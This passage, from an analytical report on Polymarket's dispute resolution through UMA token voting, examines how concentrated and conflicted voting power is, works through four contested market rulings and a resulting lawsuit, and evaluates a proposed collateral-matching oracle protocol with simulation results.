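UMA began enforcing the list on September 5, 2025, and had 177 accounts on it by November. It reported that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison. The list probably caused part of the drop, since beginners' early answers had led to many disputes, but the comparison covers two short periods, and a change in the mix of markets may also have contributed. Disputes later increased. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, which summarizes a Bloomberg analysis, reports that the dispute process settled 230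 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

Critics told The Block that clearer market rules would have helped more than limiting proposers. The change also did not restrict the people who matter most in a disputed market, since anyone can still challenge an answer and UMA holders still vote on it.

### Polymarket's influence on the result

Polymarket can influence a ruling without casting a vote, by publishing "additional context" that explains how to read the question. Voters are supposed to take these clarifications into account, but the clarifications are not allowed to change the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them, about 83% of which came after the market had opened a request with the oracle but before anyone had proposed an answer.

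A later clarification can decide the outcome. In March 2026, traders bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. According to Devor, the price of Yes climbed to 96.5 cents after a voter with about 10% of the votes announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then stated that credible reporting did not agree that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled on No.

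The secret ballot did not prevent any of this, because voters may tell each other whatever they like. Rahman and colleagues worry that when large holders show support for a false answer early, others may be afraid to vote for the true one. A clarification from Polymarket can have the same effect, even when it is correct.

Polymarket's newer contracts keep the vote but add more central control. OpenZeppelin audited the link between these contracts and UMA in July 2026. According to its audit, challenged proposals still go to UMA's voters, but an approved account called the resolver must confirm every result before the market can use it. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also settle a market directly. The audit describes this power as a way to settle stuck markets, but does not establish whether Polymarket could use it to replace a vote it disagreed with.

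Nechepurenko points out that code allowing someone to settle a market by hand does not show that anyone has done so. Polymarket's documentation still says that UMA holders decide any market challenged twice. The new contracts therefore do not seem to change who decides an ordinary dispute, although they leave Polymarket better able to step in. The company has paid refunds at least once because it thought UMA had ruled wrongly.

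In 2025, Polymarket and UMA were also researching a new oracle with EigenLayer, another blockchain project. Chepkova reports that Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming.

### A few large wallets

Several analyses agree that a small number of accounts, or wallets, hold most of the votes:

| Source | What it measured | Finding |
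|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Share of votes by wallet | Top five had 45.6%; top 13 had over 65% |
| Wall Street Journal, May 2026 | Votes in each dispute | Ten largest wallets had over half in most disputes |
| Bloomberg, May 2026 | All votes on Polymarket disputes over three years | Nine wallets had about half |

The Bloomberg figure comes from Nicole and Pogkas, in *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*. The headline slightly overstates the whales' control, because they cast half of the votes, while imposing a result takes 65% of the stake. The nine could probably block many results, but they would need help to impose one. On the figures from Rahman and colleagues, 13 wallets could impose a result by themselves.

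The Betmoar snapshot, taken while people were still submitting votes, similarly showed that 17 of the 332 voters had cast 94% of the tokens.

These figures are for wallets, and one person can own several, so control may be more concentrated than it appears. It may also be less concentrated, because a group can pool its tokens in one wallet and decide together how to vote.

### How many voters have bet

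Polymarket's website calls UMA holders "an impartial arbiter". To check this, Barron's randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over a recent four-month period and used an AI coding tool to compare blockchain records of votes and bets. In 36 of the 50, or 72%, at least one voter had a live bet on the market, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

According to Chepkova, the Journal's analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, but found a voter with a direct financial stake in only about one in five disputes.

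Sampling error does not explain the gap between 72% and 20%, because with a random sample of 50, the 95% confidence interval around the Barron's figure of 72% runs from about 58% to 83%. But the two analyses may have counted different things.

The Journal may have included votes that decided only who got the bonds, while Barron's may have looked at votes that settled markets. If 54% of disputes ended in "too early" and no voter had a bet in any of those, a 72% rate in the rest would give an overall rate of 33%. That would explain much of the gap, but not all.

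The analyses may also have used different standards for linking a voter to a bet. Both figures depend on finding at least one bettor among possibly hundreds of voters, so a small difference in method can change them a lot. If bettors are scattered among the votes at random, a 72% rate means an average of about 1.3 bettors per vote, and a 20% rate means about 0.2. The Journal would get its figure if it counted only one in six of the bettors that Barron's counted, perhaps because it ignored small bets or accepted only very clear links between wallets. The two analyses may also have covered different periods.

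Both figures could therefore be right, but the published accounts are not detailed enough to show which explanation is correct. Either figure could also be too low, because a voter who bets from an unconnected wallet will not show up in the records. The 60% figure is not conclusive either, because a voter with a Polymarket account may never have bet on the market she is judging.

### What a matching vote can mean

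Honest voters would also produce the 36 matches, damning as they look. Someone who believes the answer is Yes has good reason both to buy Yes shares and to vote Yes. She might also vote Yes because she expects others to, since UMA rewards voters for predicting the majority (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). A trader has to predict the majority too if she wants to make money, so the same prediction will guide both her vote and her bet.

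Large holders can also bet after deciding how to vote. Trading continues during the vote, so someone with 10% of the tokens can choose her vote, buy the matching shares, and then announce her choice. She profits from knowing how she will vote before other traders do.

| Why the vote matches the bet | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| She believes the answer | She votes much as similar voters without shares do |
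| She wants her shares to pay | She favours her own side more than they do, especially when her bet is large |
| She expects that answer to win | She also sides with the majority in markets she has not bet on |
| She is trading on her own voting plans | She buys shortly before she votes or announces her vote |

DL News found that wallets belonging to prominent members of a Discord trading group had won thousands of dollars in earlier disputed markets and rarely lost money in them. One member, who was among the ten biggest winners in seven such markets, denied any wrongdoing and said that the group only discussed trades and that its members often disagreed. This record is also hard to interpret, because it could come from either influencing rulings or predicting them well.

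UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes in question "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If he is right, nobody received money because of those votes, and with *p* close to zero, voters probably had little incentive to lie. Small voters would therefore be more likely to have voted from honest belief, or a guess about the majority, than from bias.

The reply is less reassuring about large ones. The Trump–Xi market moved because one voter made an announcement, and a count of that voter's tokens does not measure how the announcement affected other voters. The reply also covers only the bets that Barron's found.

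### Separating bias from belief

Much of the necessary data is public, since the blockchain records when people bought their shares and, after the reveal, how they voted. The most useful voters to study would be those who bought before the event that made the question unclear. Someone who bought Yes in early March was betting that Trump and Xi would talk, and was probably not thinking about whether Trump's word would be enough to prove it.

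Suppose 100 voters had bought Yes by then and 100 had bought No, and none of them had traded since. If 60 in each group later accepted Trump's word, their shares would not have affected their votes. If 90 of the Yes holders accepted it and only 30 of the No holders did, bias would be the most likely reason, but people with a looser definition of a conversation might also have been more willing to buy Yes.

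Repeating the comparison for the same person would deal with that problem. If a voter usually reads rules strictly but reads them generously when she holds Yes shares, her general outlook cannot explain the change. The inequality also implies that bias should be strongest when the vote is close, the bet is large and the voter has many tokens, a pattern that honest belief should not produce.

Researchers could also check, on questions whose answers later became certain, whether the mistakes of voters who had bet tended to favour their own shares. A clean comparison group is hard to find because some voters who appear to have no bet will have one under another name, which would make bettors and non-bettors look more alike than they are.

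### How much it matters, and who else could vote

Polymarket also replied that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote in the previous 12 months. By that count, few markets end in a vote, but the percentage understates the share of money involved. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that disputed markets make up a far larger share of trading than of markets. Bloomberg's 230 contracts in April had more than $1 billion in trading volume, although that figure overstates what bettors could have won from a false ruling.

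The best-known defence of voters who bet comes from one who uses the name Scout. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding shares in them, but told the Journal that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". A group called UMA.rocks removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation.

Scout has a point about knowledge, because disputes often depend on small details in the rules, and people with money at stake are more likely to have read them. In the instructor rating markets, too, students who could affect the payout brought much of the new information. With 11 disputes a day and a reward of a dollar or so for getting one right, anyone else has little reason to study them carefully.

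But people can know about prediction markets without betting on the disputed one. An experienced trader could vote only on questions she has no money in. UMA's rules discourage abstaining, because missing a vote costs the same 0.1% as voting for the losing answer. Someone with $5,100 in tokens would pay $5.10 to skip a vote on her own bet, and someone with 10% of the stake would pay about $1,000. When a holder that large sits out, 72% of the remaining stake has to agree instead of 65%, so the vote is also more likely to fail.

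UMA could waive the fine for voters who declare a bet and abstain, so that they are not penalized for doing the right thing. This would not stop other voters from hiding their bets and voting.

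## Four disputed Polymarket rulings

After four rulings between March 2025 and June 2026, losing traders accused UMA voters or Polymarket of cheating them. Voters may have lied for profit, but they may also have chosen the answer they expected the majority to choose, struggled with an unclear question, or taken their answer from Polymarket. Surveys of UMA voters' bets do not explain why any particular dispute ended as it did.

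### Ukraine's minerals, March 2025

The tracking site Accrue lists the first market as "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" Under the market's rules, which Struct reproduces, it would resolve to Yes if the United States and Ukraine agreed to "any deal" involving Ukrainian rare earth elements by March 31, 2025. An announcement was enough, even if the deal never took effect, but the evidence had to be official information from the two governments.

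UMA's voters ruled that there was a Ukraine deal, although neither government had confirmed one and the market had six days left to run. They could have answered "too early" instead. The price of Yes rose from 9 cents to $1 between March 24 and 25, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025). Traders had put about $7 million into the market, or $9 million by Struct's count.

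Critics suspected BornTooLate.eth, a wallet that had voted Yes and held about 1.3 million UMA tokens. They also alleged that a single holder had cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. Both figures could be right if that holder used several wallets. Defenders of the vote replied that the deciding voters were regulars who did not trade on Polymarket and wanted to avoid the penalty for losing.

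A quarter of the votes was not enough to impose an answer, because 65% of staked tokens have to agree. Other people with at least 40% of the stake must also have voted Yes.

There is also little sign of a large profit. CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) reports that the most successful account made just over $55,000 and the least successful lost about $73,000. It contrasts these sums with the more than $2 million that 1.3 million tokens would have cost. That comparison is a little misleading, since the wallet's owner had started buying the tokens over a year earlier and still had them after the vote. A dishonest voter risks a fall in the tokens' price. At about $1.54 a token, a 3% fall would have cost the owner $60,000, more than the biggest winner made.

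This makes voting falsely for profit look like a poor plan, but it does not rule it out. One person could have split a larger win across several accounts or bet on another site. CoinDesk did not connect the wallet to any Yes shares.

The defenders' explanation fits the payment rule. The 0.1% fine on 1.3 million tokens came to about $2,000, which would matter to someone with no bet. But a voter who wants to side with the majority still needs a reason to expect a Yes majority. Traders had given Yes a 9% chance, and a Polymarket spokesperson later wrote that the ruling went against "our clarification". The fine can explain why voters joined a majority that was already forming, perhaps around a few large holders, but not why that majority favored Yes.

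The wording may have helped the Yes side, because the rules required an agreement but did not mention a signature. ABC News reported that the two countries had agreed terms and might sign soon, according to a summary from USSC, an Australian research centre. But a news report is not official information from two governments, so Yes still looks like the wrong answer. Polymarket's market for the following month had stricter wording, according to Struct, and required both countries to sign or formally adopt a deal. A later version, preserved in Orrery's *Trump x Ukraine mineral deal signed before June?*, stated that announcements alone would not count.

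Polymarket agreed that the market had settled too soon, but refused refunds because this was not a "market failure". In June 2024, however, it had rejected a ruling by UMA's voters and refunded traders. The voters had found too little evidence that Barron Trump had helped create a cryptocurrency called DJT, as described in DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token*.

### Zelensky's suit, July 2025

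On May 22, 2025, Polymarket opened the market "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" Yes would win if someone photographed or filmed Ukraine's president in a suit by June 30 and credible reporting confirmed it. On June 24, Volodymyr Zelensky went to a NATO event in the Netherlands in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt instead of his usual military-style clothes. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*, a community-run Polymarket account posted that he was "in a suit". Vuk Digital's *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), which argues for Yes, counts more than 50 major outlets that called it a suit.

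UMA's voters disagreed by a wide margin in three votes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*:

| Dispute | Yes | No | Too early ("no suit yet") | 50 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 25 | 7.26% | – | 92.74% | – |
| June 30 | 6.00% | 0.24% | 93.76% | – |
| July 4 | 5.44% | 93.25% | 1.30% | 0.02% |

The market settled on No on July 8. Yes had only been a proposed answer and never won more than 8% of any vote, though The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* describes the settlement as reversing an original Yes.

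Voters could use earlier rulings to coordinate. Bankless points out that an identical market the month before had settled on No, even though Zelensky had worn a similar black outfit while it was open. A voter might have followed that ruling because she thought similar cases should be decided the same way, or because she expected everyone else to follow it.

By the July vote, voters had almost no reason to dissent. Yes had already lost two votes by at least 12 to one, so a voter with 10,000 tokens who believed the jacket was part of a suit could expect to lose 10 tokens by voting Yes, without changing the result. The 93% therefore shows that voters agreed on what the ruling would be, but not that 93% of them thought the outfit was not a suit. Almost nobody chose the option that paid each side 50 cents, though it might have been a reasonable answer given that "suit" had no agreed meaning.

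Bets probably did not decide the result. Yes shares never traded above 20 cents in the final days. Someone planning to profit from a false ruling would normally buy the cheap answer and vote for it, but these voters chose No, the expensive one. People who already owned No shares did have a motive to vote No, since 100,000 No shares would have been worth nothing after a Yes ruling. But even if voters with a quarter of all votes chose No only to protect their shares, and would otherwise have chosen Yes, No would still have led by 68% to 30% without their bets.

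UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Craig of DL News that voters have "a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules", but in this case the rules did not define "suit".

People kept betting despite the confusion over the word "suit". Total trading reached $242 million, a little above the $237 million that many reports give. The Defiant found that about $138 million of this, more than 57%, was traded in the last six days, when the market should already have settled. Nothing Zelensky wore by then could affect the answer, so these traders were betting on how the voters would rule.

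### Trump and Xi, March 2026

The third question was "Will Trump talk to Xi Jinping in March?" The rules, quoted in Accrue's *Who will Trump talk to in March?*, counted any conversation in person, by phone or by video between March 1 and March 31, 2026. The source for the ruling was to be "a consensus of credible reporting."

Two weeks into the Iran War, reporters asked Donald Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he answered, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report the two leaders' calls, never confirmed one. Voters therefore had to decide whether many reports of Trump's claim amounted to a consensus that it was true.

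The large voter made the announcement on Discord on the evening of March 29, and Devor found no fresh news that could have caused the rise to 96.5 cents. Dozens of voters switched to No after Polymarket declared at the end of the month that there was no such consensus. According to Accrue's listing, people had traded $361,000 in this market when Yes cost 16 cents. The total eventually reached $12 million, so about 97% of the trading came later.

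Polymarket's clarification contained no new evidence about whether Trump and Xi had spoken. The people who switched must have accepted its reading of the rules, or expected enough others to accept it. Their votes don't show which, because a voter who disagreed with Polymarket but expected its reading to prevail would also have switched to avoid the fine.

Devor identified two voters who held No shares and voted No. They had a clear conflict of interest, but their votes are weak evidence of bias because many people without a bet had the same reason to vote No by the end. The evidence would be stronger if the two had chosen No while the price of Yes was above 90 cents, when traders expected a Yes majority. This might be possible to check, because the blockchain records when a scrambled vote arrives. However, an honest voter who distrusted Trump's remark could also have chosen No at that point.

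A large voter could also make money from the announcement itself. If she bought 100,000 Yes shares at 16 cents, announced her vote, and sold at 96.5 cents, she would make $80,500 before anyone had ruled on the question. She could then change her vote, as dozens of people did here, and keep the profit without voting dishonestly in the final count or being on the winning side. Devor does not report whether the voter who made the announcement held any shares.

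The inequality *pn* > *L* doesn't cover this sort of profit, because it assumes that the bettor keeps her shares until settlement. Fines don't deter it, because the voter can profit from the announcement and still finish on the winning side.

### Strategy's 32 bitcoins, May 2026

The fourth market was about whether MicroStrategy, now called Strategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. The company is known for buying bitcoin and holding it. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* (2026) preserves the rules as they stood on May 6, before the dispute. Yes would win if the company sold any of its bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on May 31. The rules listed information from the company and blockchain data as the main sources, with credible reporting as a further source.

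On June 1, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31, for about $2.5 million. The sale was only 0.0038% of its holdings, but the market's rules required only the sale of "any" bitcoin. At 1 p.m. that day, Polymarket posted a clarification that ended: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify."

The price of Yes moved as follows, according to Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm, and The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026):

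| When | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| Before the filing | About 10 cents |
| After the filing, June 1 | About 80 cents |
| Seconds after the clarification | Below 1 cent |
| After two challenges, before the final ruling | About 12 cents |
| Afternoon of June 3 | About 0.3 cents |

One person, who regarded Yes shares as free money, had bought roughly 700,000 of them at about 76 cents each, for around $530,000. May 31 had passed, and the filing left little doubt that Strategy had sold by then, so the 24-cent discount was the market's estimate of the risk of a No ruling.

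While the final vote was pending, The Defiant reported more than $60 million in trading. Galaxy reported $301 million on June 3. CryptoSlate's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* (2026) shows $217 million of open interest on June 4, apparently for the whole series of markets with different deadlines. Not all of that open interest depended on the May 31 ruling.

Two people proposed No, both proposals were challenged, and the question went to UMA's voters. On June 3, 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The markets with deadlines of June 30 and December 31 settled on Yes without a dispute.

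### Which date counted

Galaxy gives the fullest case for Yes. The original rules required the sale, but not its announcement, to happen by the deadline. The company's filing, which the rules named as a main source, dated the sale within the period. Galaxy concludes that Polymarket changed the rules after people had placed their bets. It also discloses that it held Yes shares, so it stood to gain from a Yes ruling.

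On the rules as written, Yes looks like the better answer, even though the firm arguing for it had bet on it. Polymarket tells traders in its documentation that the rules, and not the title, determine how a market settles, and nobody reading the rules in May would have known that evidence had to exist by the deadline. The best argument for No is that a market cannot use information that did not exist when it ended. This has some force, because without any cut-off for evidence Polymarket could never safely settle such a market on No; a later filing might always reveal an earlier sale. But the rules could have allowed a week or two for filings. A cut-off at the same minute as the deadline excludes a sale made on the last evening unless the company announces it almost at once.

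Voters with No shares probably didn't decide the outcome, because the majority was so large. LeoDex's *Polymarket splits Strategy bitcoin contracts on May vs. June disclosure timing* reports that the four largest No voters together had nearly 7 million votes, more than 25 times the entire Yes side. These figures imply that No won about 98% of the remaining votes too. But if UMA holders had staked about 20 million tokens, as a snapshot from around that time indicates, the four voters had close to the 35% needed to block any result.

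BornTooLate.eth cast the largest vote, 3.11 million tokens for No. This vote followed Polymarket's clarification, though it had voted against the one on Ukraine fourteen months earlier. UMA contributor Kevin Chan cast another 1.53 million for No. Neither vote reveals a motive. The price of Yes was under a cent within seconds of the clarification, so anyone voting Yes could expect to lose. BornTooLate.eth's fine for voting Yes would have been about $1,600, at 51 cents a token.

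A trader called willo2, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued before the final ruling that voters were "forced to ratify it" even if they thought the result ridiculous. Voters had to respect Polymarket's rules, willo2 said, and the clarification had become one of them. This explains the 98.6% vote more plausibly than a conspiracy of people with No shares does. It also means the vote provided almost no independent check on whether the clarification was right.

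### Who controls the clarification

Clarifications are officially only guidance, but Galaxy argues that voters treat them as binding and have never overturned one. The Ukraine ruling is an exception, since Polymarket complained that it contradicted the company's clarification. But the Trump–Xi and Strategy votes both followed Polymarket's reading, and traders in the Strategy market treated the dispute as nearly over as soon as they saw that reading.

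If voters reliably follow clarifications, the person who writes one has a *p* close to 1 in the inequality *pn* > *L*, without owning any UMA tokens. That person only has to choose between two readings of a question, not lie about an event. Knowing the choice in advance is also valuable. Yes shares were at about 80 cents just before 1 p.m. on June 1, so No shares should have cost about 20 cents. Someone who knew what Polymarket was about to post could have bought 100,000 No shares for about $20,000 and sold them moments later for about $99,000, if enough people were willing to trade at those prices.

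Some of the largest Yes holders accused Polymarket of waiting for the filing so that well-informed traders could sell their Yes shares to people reacting to the news. Galaxy repeats the accusation but gives no evidence. It is impossible to tell from the price movements whether the accusation is true, because an honest clarification at 1 p.m. would have caused the same collapse.

Clarifications can improve rulings. In the Ukraine case, following Polymarket's clarification would have kept voters from declaring a deal that nobody had confirmed. In the Trump–Xi case, Polymarket reasonably interpreted a rule that did not specify whether one participant's word was enough, but it did so after heavy trading. The Strategy clarification is harder to defend because the original rules already seemed to answer the question.

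Galaxy proposes that Polymarket state, when it opens a market, whether the answer depends on the event itself or on its public confirmation, and not change that standard later. This would have prevented the Strategy dispute and probably the one over Trump and Xi. In the suit dispute, Polymarket would also have needed to define "suit". Galaxy also wants voters who hold a position in a market to abstain, at least in high-value disputes. This would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but it probably wouldn't have changed the Strategy ruling, where 98.6% of votes were on one side.

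### The lawsuit over the Strategy ruling

Two holders of Yes shares, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued on July 3, 2026, in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name. The defendants include Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, its marketing chief, Matthew Modabber, and two companies that do business as Polymarket, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026).

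Wood and Bush claim that Polymarket broke its contract with them by adding a requirement after the event. They also allege unjust enrichment, deceptive practices and false advertising, on the grounds that Polymarket had promised to settle markets by rules fixed in advance. They want the $1 a share that a Yes ruling would have paid, further damages and an injunction.

The plaintiffs do not need to prove that any UMA voter lied or had a bet. If the judge treats the clarification as a change to the contract, Polymarket could be liable even if every voter followed it in good faith. Polymarket may answer that its terms allow clarifications and leave the final decision to UMA. Polymarket cannot reverse a final UMA result under its own rules, so the plaintiffs' most likely remedy is money.

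The dispute did not stop people from using Polymarket. Its main platform had a record $10.7 billion of trading in June, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Other markets may account for the growth, but it counts against the theory that voters will be careful because a bad ruling would drive customers away.

Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant reported the suit. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a judgment or settlement.

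## Matching voters' deposits to the money at risk: a 2026 protocol

In the Strategy dispute, the wallet that cast the largest vote held UMA tokens worth about $1.6 million and risked a fine of only about $1,600. Liu and colleagues propose a protocol under which voters who back a false answer can lose all the money they have put behind it. Voters may still bet on the markets they judge, but a vote opens only once they have committed enough money that a false ruling would cost its backers at least as much as they could win from it.

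UMA once planned a similar rule for its whole system, to keep the cost of corrupting the vote above the profit. UMA would have used its fees to buy back tokens whenever a majority of the votes cost less than an attacker could gain by corrupting the oracle (OpenZeppelin, 2020). That rule, like Augur's target for REP, relies on a token's market value. Liu and colleagues object that a fall in a token's price is unrelated to what someone can win from a particular market and compensates nobody.

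### From a challenge to a payout

The protocol exists only as a paper and a simulation. It would work as follows:

1. As on UMA, someone proposes an answer with a bond, and others have a chance to challenge it.
2. If someone does, the market joins a batch of disputed markets. The protocol estimates how much a false ruling could win in each one and announces a reward for voting.
3. Voters decide how much of their deposit to commit to each market.
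4. The protocol admits the markets that have enough money behind them. The rest wait for a later batch.
5. Voters check the evidence and vote. The market pays out as soon as the votes decide it.
6. The money behind the winning answer stays locked for a set time, such as 48 hours. Anyone who thinks the answer is false can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer.
7. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who backed the false answer lose the money they used to support it, which goes to the traders they harmed. The original payout stands. Otherwise, the voters get their money back with the reward.

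Traders would often be paid sooner than on UMA, where a vote takes about 48 hours even if the result is clear early on.

### How much money a vote needs

Let *π* be the most that a false ruling could win, and *α* the fraction of the committed money that is enough to decide the vote. If voters have committed *W* dollars in total, liars need at least *αW* to win. They lose all of it if the reviewer rules against them, so lying does not pay as long as *αW* is at least *π*. The market therefore needs

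*W* ≥ *r*, where *r* = *π*/*α*.

Suppose a market has $1.3 million of open interest and an answer needs 65% of the votes. Then *r* is $1.3 million / 0.65, or $2 million. A group that wants to force a false answer must put at least $1.3 million behind it, which is also the most the group can win. The protocol therefore keeps *pn* from exceeding *L* even in the worst case, where the liars are certain to decide the outcome and own every share in the false answer.

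The P + epsilon bribe would no longer be free either, for the same reason as in an Augur fork.

However, the formula has no safety margin. Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024), in *Robust Restaking Networks*, give an example of two people whose deposits together equal what an attack could win. One holds 1% of the deposits and the other holds 99%. If a software error wipes out the 1%, the other person can win more from an attack than her deposit is worth. They show that with a 10% margin, a sudden loss of 0.1% of all deposits can never lead to a total loss of more than 1.1%.

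A 10% margin would raise the requirement in the example from $2 million to $2.2 million. The margin would also help if voters deposit a token whose price moves, because a 10% fall during the vote would reduce the $1.3 million behind a false answer to $1.17 million.

### One deposit, several markets

A voter may commit the same deposit to several markets at once. This practice, known as restaking, is common on Ethereum. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (Bar-Zur and Eyal, 2025) puts the deposits in such systems at more than $20 billion. The Block's *EigenLayer, Polymarket and UMA collaborate on 'next-gen oracle'* (2025) reports that the oracle those three teams were researching would also use restaking.

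A liar can lose each deposited dollar only once. Chitra and Pai (2024) point out in *How much should you pay for restaking security?* that when two services rely on the same person's deposit, attacking both together becomes more profitable.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a voter with a deposit of 1 and two markets that each require 3/5. If her deposit is $1 million, each market requires $600,000. She can back either market alone, but if she is the only voter, she cannot back both, because together they require $1.2 million.

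When there are many voters, the protocol divides each market's requirement among them in proportion to what they committed. A voter who supplies *w* of the *W* dollars committed to a market is responsible for *r* × *w*/*W*. The total she is responsible for across all markets must not exceed her deposit.

Other voters can therefore reduce the amount she is responsible for. Suppose she commits $600,000 to each of the two markets, and another voter commits $1 million to one of them. She is responsible for the full $600,000 in the market she backs alone. In the other, she has supplied $600,000 of the $1.6 million committed, so she is responsible for $225,000. The total is $825,000, and the protocol admits both markets.

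This limit on reuse is stricter than it has to be. With a 65% threshold, a false ruling in one of the $600,000 markets could win at most $390,000. A voter who was the sole backer of two such markets could win $780,000 by lying in both, but she would lose at least that much. She could come out ahead only with a third market, winning $1.17 million against a deposit of $1 million.

An exact test would be hard to run. Bar-Zur and Eyal prove that searching a general restaking network for a profitable attack is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. A cautious rule that a computer can check immediately is a reasonable substitute. This protocol adapts its rule from EigenLayer.

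Liu and colleagues prove that deposits can back a set of markets only if the markets' combined requirements are no more than the total deposits. The same limit would apply if each dollar could support only one market, so reusing deposits doesn't increase the total they can back. Reuse does let voters offer their whole deposit to several markets without first working out how to divide it.

### Why no group of voters can profit

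The security theorem states that no group of voters can win more from false rulings than it loses in deposits if every admitted market has its required money and every voter is within her limit. This holds whether the group votes falsely in one market or in many, and whether its members have placed bets themselves or taken bribes from people who have.

The proof divides the possible winnings among the liars and compares each one's share with what she loses. Suppose a market has $1.3 million of open interest and voters have committed exactly $2 million to it. Two of them put $800,000 and $500,000 behind the false answer, and the proof assigns them the same amounts of the winnings. If voters had committed $4 million, the liars would have needed $2.6 million to win, and the proof would assign them only 50 cents of winnings for each dollar they put behind the false answer.

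Each market has its required money, so a liar's share of the winnings from that market is at most the sum she used there. The limit on reuse means that her shares from all the markets add up to no more than her deposit. So no liar's total share is more than she loses, and the liars as a group win no more than they lose.

### Paying voters to check the evidence

Liu and colleagues point out that a system that never opened a vote would satisfy the theorem. The protocol therefore also has to persuade voters to commit money, and they will not do so if they earn too little to justify the work of reading the evidence. UMA's fines for missed votes depend on the size of a voter's stake, not on how hard the question is.

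Liu and colleagues compare paying voters a fixed rate per dollar committed with dividing a fixed pool among them in proportion to their commitments. In their example, a market needs only $10 in deposits. One voter has $100 and would put 90 cents' worth of effort into checking, while another has $1,000 and would put in $5 worth. The lowest rate that attracts either voter is half a cent per dollar, which brings in the larger voter and costs $5. A $1 pool can attract the smaller voter alone, whose $100 is more than the market needs.

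To set the pool for a single market, the protocol ranks voters by their checking cost per dollar of deposit. It goes down the list, adding each voter whose share of the pool would cover her cost, and chooses the smallest pool that brings in enough deposits.

Suppose a market needs $2 million in deposits, checking the outcome costs each voter $1, and three voters have deposits of $1.5 million, $1 million and $500,000. A reward pool of $2.50 is enough. The two largest voters join and receive $1.50 and $1. The third stays out because she would get only about 42 cents. A voter with $5,100 would get half a cent. The protocol would probably leave most decisions to a few large holders, even more than UMA does.

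Handling several markets at once is harder because voters who can back each market separately may exceed their limits when they back them all. For a batch of markets, the protocol picks voters, starting with the largest, until their deposits cover every requirement. It then makes each pool big enough to pay those voters for checking even if everyone else joins and takes a share.

The protocol has to estimate what checking costs each voter. Liu and colleagues suggest using past behaviour and asking voters for quotes, but a voter who expects to be needed has a reason to overstate the cost.

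They also assume that anyone who joins a vote checks the evidence and learns the truth. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021) describes the alternative, a "lazy equilibrium" in which voters always give the same answer and collect their pay without checking. The risk of losing a large deposit gives voters a good reason to check. But paying out as soon as the result is clear seems to require counting votes as they arrive, and late voters can copy early ones if they can see the count.

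### Trying it on Polymarket's disputes

Liu and colleagues simulated the protocol on 3,029 Polymarket markets that people had challenged before June 2026. They used each market's open interest at the time of the challenge as the possible gain, applied UMA's 65% threshold, and calculated the dollar value of the tokens that UMA's voters then had on deposit.

They had no data on what checking costs, so they tried averages of 20 cents, $1 and $4. The first represents help from an AI system, and the other two represent about 5 and 20 minutes of a person's time at $12 an hour. Individual costs ranged from a quarter of the average to four times it. They ran each market 1,000 times and also tested 401 batches of markets that UMA had put to a vote together.

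| Average cost of checking | Reward that covers 99% of single markets | Median reward for a batch | Reward that covers 95% of batches | Reward that covers 99% of batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | About $20 | $3 | $22 | $200 |
| $1 | About $120 | $13 | $109 | $1,002 |
| $4 | About $480 | $51 | $435 | $4,009 |

The single-market figures cover only markets for which UMA's voters had enough on deposit. In those markets, the $750 bond that the loser of a challenge forfeits would nearly always pay for the vote. The rewards are low because one or a few large voters can usually supply all the money a market needs. With so few voters, the process is closer to a bonded answer on Reality.eth than to a vote, except that the bond has to match the open interest.

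The simulation leaves out two costs that grow with the deposit. A voter who locks up $2 million for 48 hours, and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on it, gives up about $550. She also risks the reviewer wrongly taking her deposit. With a $120 reward and no cost of checking, that risk is worth taking only if its probability is below about 1 in 17,000.

The people in the data had also deposited their tokens when a losing vote cost them 0.1%, and they might deposit far less if they could lose everything. The rewards in the table are therefore best treated as payment for voters' reading time alone, and real rewards would probably be higher.

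### Twenty-four markets with too little behind them

In 24 of the 3,029 markets, the requirement was larger than UMA voters' total deposits. In those markets, someone who held all the shares in a false answer could have used 65% of the deposits to force that answer and made a profit even if she had lost every token she voted with. Under UMA's own rules, she would have kept those tokens.

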